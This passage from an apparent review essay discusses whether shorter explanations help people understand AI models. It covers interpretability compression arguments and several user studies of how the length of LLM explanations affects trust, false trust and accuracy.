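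A short description of the computation would help only if people could understand its terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. They propose the principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture about any intelligence, within some limit on complexity, that has learned to explain things. The conjecture is that people can understand everything important to that intelligence's behaviour, or, in its weak form, most of it.

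Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments for the conjecture, but they consider the weak form essential to the field's success. They leave the limit on complexity for others to define, so nobody can yet test the conjecture as stated. The strong form also allows people plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids, so it could be true even if most people failed to understand a short explanation in the few minutes an experiment usually gives them.

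Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use the weak form to connect compression with human understanding. They measure the length of an explanation as the bits needed to describe the model's parts and wiring plus the bits needed to relate those parts to human concepts. Compression improves the explanation only if it removes at least as many bits of the first kind as it adds of the second. For example, a new decomposition might cut the description of the model from 1,000 bits to 700. If the bits needed to relate its parts to human concepts rise from 200 to 400, the total falls from 1,200 to 1,100. If they rise to 600, the total is 1,300 and the explanation is worse.

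They are optimistic mainly because the regularities a model uses to solve a task often match concepts people use for the same task. To close a quotation correctly, a model has to track which mark opened it, as a programmer does, and Gao's circuit contains a part that does this. If compression leaves only such regularities, people should find them familiar.

The main reason for doubt is that a capable model may also rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to its behaviour but cannot be translated into human terms. A compact description built from such concepts would be useless to people. Gauderis and colleagues accept that "a concise description is not necessarily easy for a human to interpret".

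They prove that compression always improves the explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions only to models that are no harder to interpret. The proof does not assume explanatory optimism, but its condition is a link between brevity and understanding that itself needs evidence. They suggest favouring properties such as sparsity but report no experiment on whether people find the resulting models easier to interpret.

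The existing experiments don't settle the question either. Gao and colleagues found familiar concepts in circuits they had chosen because the circuits looked simple. In the broader test of single weights, no description passed for 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao's model. Some of those weights may do something alien to humans, but others have too little effect to measure reliably, or depend on meanings that a short Python function cannot express.

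## Written explanations from language models: length and confidence

Language models usually support their answers with a few sentences of explanation. The length of this explanation can change while the evidence stays the same. A longer feature list names more features, and a longer extract shows more of the input, but a written explanation can double in length by restating its point.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) includes several explanations of one physics answer. A moving 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it, and the question is what the two carts then have in common. The right answer is their velocity, and the only reason needed is that they are stuck together. GPT-3.5 gave that reason in some versions, but also defined velocity and repeated the answer. One short version instead called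 velocity "a vector quantity that is conserved in collisions", which is false, so a reader could accept the right answer for a wrong reason. If the first cart was moving at 4 metres per second, the pair moves at 1.5 × 4 / 2, or 3 metres per second, so velocity is not conserved.

A written justification also need not describe how the model reached its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" for any details that support an answer, whether or not they reflect the model's internal process. Most experiments on these texts therefore measure people's responses rather than faithfulness. They test how readily people accept the model's answers, which is close to plausibility, and whether people can use the text to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a form of comprehension.

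### Longer explanations and higher confidence

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people for two experiments. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers deliberately included questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

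In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths, each written with three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). The median length was 115, 64 or 95 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, and 34, 24 or 24 words for the short ones. The third version had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

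People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when they saw only the statement of certainty. The Bayes factors for these two differences were 25 and over 100. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference. A factor of 25 means the data are 25 times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none.

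The longer explanations didn't help people judge which answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a person gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data are about four times as likely if there is no difference as if there is one.

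Both scores are low partly because of the experiment's design. The researchers showed each question with all three levels of certainty, to different people, so "I am not sure" appeared as often with right answers as with wrong ones and couldn't help people tell them apart. In the first experiment, which used the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was 0.59 to 0.60, well below the 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities.

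The researchers then reanalyzed the second experiment using only the ratings for which the explanation's few words about certainty matched the model's own certainty. People's confidence in these cases was closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had seen the ordinary explanations. Adding dozens of words of reasoning did not produce these improvements.

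The models wrote each version of an explanation separately and often included more reasons in the long ones, so we can't tell whether people responded to the number of words or to the number of apparent reasons. Most participants also knew little about the exam subjects. When they overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A physicist might have gained more from a long explanation, since it offers more statements to check.

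*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) seems to conflict with this result, since differences in length between the explanations of two options did not significantly predict which option people chose (odds ratio 1.24, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.84). But the explanations averaged only 29 words in one group and 34 in another, so length had little chance to matter, and the interval still allows for a sizeable effect.

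### Did shorter summaries mislead people less?

Many recent models generate a long reasoning trace before they answer, and companies often show users only a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared traces with summaries and with explanations written after the answer.

The participants were 125 high-school graduates, with 25 assigned to each of five groups. Each person judged whether the answers to eight mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were right. They knew the basics of these subjects, but most of the problems were too hard for them to solve. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and each correct judgment earned a 25-cent bonus.

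DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and the traces. A second model summarised each trace in under 250 words. A third model wrote the other explanations, which argued either for the answer in up to 250 words or for and against it in up to 250 words each. In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points | False trust |
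| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

People who saw summaries accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw full traces, but they also accepted fewer right ones, and the second gap was larger. False trust was therefore slightly higher with summaries. The summaries seem to have made people more sceptical in general without making them better at spotting mistakes.

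Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 14 percentage points. The differences between summaries and traces were 3 and 9 points, both within that margin. The study gives no good evidence that shortening a trace protects people from wrong answers, but it is too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

The two-sided explanations could be twice as long as the one-sided ones, yet people who read them accepted the fewest wrong answers. If a larger study confirms this result, the content of the extra text matters more than its length. Readers can weigh an argument against the answer alongside the argument for it, whereas a second argument for the answer gives them another reason to agree.

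Palod and colleagues state in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation, but by their own measure, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them with little basis for a judgment. Acceptance of wrong answers was higher with one-sided explanations, but by less than 4 points.

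Summaries may work better than full traces for readers who already know how to solve a problem. Among people who said they knew how, those with summaries judged 79% of answers correctly, compared with 64% for those with full traces. Among people who thought they could solve it given more time, those with summaries judged 52% correctly, compared with 62% for those with full traces. A summary might be enough to remind someone of a familiar method but leave out steps that a less confident reader needs. These comparisons are tentative because they split each group of 25 people by familiarity.

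Participants also reported whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. The one-sided explanations were rated helpful most often, but they came from a model that had no part in producing the answers, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached them.

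People's sense that they had understood was also a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

### What the extra text contains

Kim and colleagues compared a language model's answers with and without an explanation in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. They used twelve questions with two possible answers that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw the model's answer, which was right half the time, and then gave their own. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation of at most 180 words, some with three links to sources, and some with both.

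| What people saw with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% when the answer was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong. People were apparently just as satisfied with the explanation when the answer was wrong.

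Explanations still raised people's overall accuracy slightly here, from 44.5% to 47.7%, when half of the model's answers were right. Links alone raised it to 52.6%, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Both effects depend on how often the model is right. If it were right on only one question in ten, the same rates would give an accuracy of 26.3% without explanations and 23.3% with them.

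The experiment shows one way that shortening explanations could do harm, although it did not compare long explanations with short ones. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil supported "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Cutting the population figures to shorten the Brazil explanation would have removed the evidence of the mistake. However, Kim and colleagues did not plan these contradictions, and the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

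*The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) describes a similar trade-off among clinicians. Seven primary care practitioners and a nurse practitioner diagnosed fictional patients who had balance disorders, using a prototype that suggested a diagnosis. One of the prototype's two versions described the facts behind each suggestion more fully.

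The fuller explanation increased clinicians' trust but led them to over-rely on the system by agreeing with wrong suggestions. With less detail, they doubted the system and sometimes rejected correct suggestions in favour of their own judgment. Displaying the system's confidence had only a slight effect. Eight people are too few to estimate how strong these tendencies are, but shorter explanations again seem to have reduced acceptance of both good and bad advice.

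The prototype was not a language model, and "detail" meant more facts about the case, not more words about the same facts. The clinicians also asked for more information to help them check that the disorder fitted the patient and compare it with other possible diagnoses. This would make the explanation longer, but it would give the reader grounds for rejecting the suggestion, as the arguments for and against did in Palod's study.

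### Conciseness and usefulness to people

The best human evidence for conciseness comes from *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies "free-text rationales", which are explanations the model writes itself instead of selecting words from the input. People answered a question, read a model's rationale and answered again. A rationale counted as useful if the majority answer was wrong before people read it and right afterwards.

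Only 18% of the rationales for one set of questions and 15% for another were useful. The figures are low partly because a rationale could not count as useful if people already knew the answer. In the first set, the majority was right both before and after reading 47% of the rationales, and wrong after reading the remaining 35%. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two versions of the smaller T5, all several generations old.

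Joshi and colleagues asked for other ratings of the same texts, including whether each one was concise, by which they meant free of redundant content rather than low in word count. One useful rationale listed fourteen presidents to answer whether the economist Alan Greenspan had lived through at least thirteen. Each entry is a different president, and a list of only five would not have answered the question.

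The abstract reports that conciseness is correlated with usefulness, but the evidence in the appendix is much weaker. The researchers fitted a statistical model to estimate the log-odds of a rationale being useful. The estimate was −0.540 for concise rationales and −0.714 for others, or probabilities of 37% and 33%. They conclude that no single property is a good indicator because all the log-odds are negative. That reasoning is mistaken, since a negative value means only that the probability is below half. Whether conciseness is a good indicator depends on the difference between concise and other rationales, which is small.

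Conciseness combined with new information raised the log-odds by a further 0.169, but the standard deviation was 0.32, so the true effect could easily be zero. Rationales with six properties counted as good, including giving away the answer, did better, with an estimated probability of 53%, compared with 33% for rationales with none.

The ratings were also unreliable. Raters' agreement about conciseness was 0.39 for GPT-3's rationales and only 0.10 to 0.16 for the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If people can't agree on which explanations are concise, a real benefit of conciseness is hard to detect. The study weakly supports removing redundancy, and it doesn't test a limit on length.

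### Sufficiency with a model as the reader

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, did vary length systematically, but with a language model as the reader. They start from the idea that a good explanation Z keeps the information in a question X that bears on the right answer Y and discards the rest. In theory, one would choose the Z that maximises

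I(Z; Y) − β · I(X; Z),

where I is the amount of information that two things share and β sets the price of carrying information over from the question. Nobody can calculate these quantities for the models they used, so they replaced each with a proxy. Sufficiency is the probability that a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, gives to the right answer after reading the question, the options and the explanation. Conciseness is the percentage cut from the explanation's length.

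Seven models explained their answers to 2,590 school science questions in English and in a Persian translation. The researchers then told the models to shorten each explanation by 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Before the small model read an explanation, the researchers masked any option letters or exact copies of an option's text.

Without an explanation, the small model answered 71% of the English questions correctly. With full explanations, it answered 85% to 91% correctly, depending on which model had written them. When the explanations were shortened by 90%, accuracy stayed above 84% for those by DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, preserving at least about two-thirds of the gain, but fell below 75% for those by Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small. Some models can evidently fit most of the information the small model needs into a few words, though accuracy and sufficiency both declined as the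 explanations got shorter.

The sufficiency scores are less convincing. In Persian, two of the seven models' full explanations scored below the reported baseline of 72.8% without explanations, but that baseline is probably wrong. The small model chose the right option for only 47.9% of the Persian questions. Whenever it chose a wrong option, the right one had a probability of at most 50%. The average probability of the right option therefore can't exceed 47.9 + 0.5 × 52.1, or about 74%, and reaching 72.8% would require near-certainty on almost every right answer and a near-tie on almost every wrong one.

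Zahedzadeh and Bahrak write that concise explanations are closer to human efficiency in reasoning, but they did not test this with people. A few words may also be enough for a language model to choose the right answer because they hint at it. If the right option is "evaporation", the phrase "liquid becoming vapour" would not be masked and would reveal the answer. A person might pick the right option from the same hint without understanding why it is right.

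*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) also used models as readers, giving them worked examples with different kinds of explanations. It found no clear relationship between length and usefulness. The explanations that models wrote for themselves were often longer than those by people or other models, but generally no better. Length varied along with the writer, so the study did not isolate the effect of shortening an explanation.

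An explanation can be sufficient for the right answer without accounting for the answer the model gave. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) use "sufficiency" to mean that an explanation accounts for the model's own answer, which is a matter of faithfulness. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* examines faithfulness in 75 models, including the trade-off between conciseness and comprehensiveness. An explanation that mentions every fact in a question is certain to include the ones that affected the answer, but it doesn't tell the reader which ones they were.
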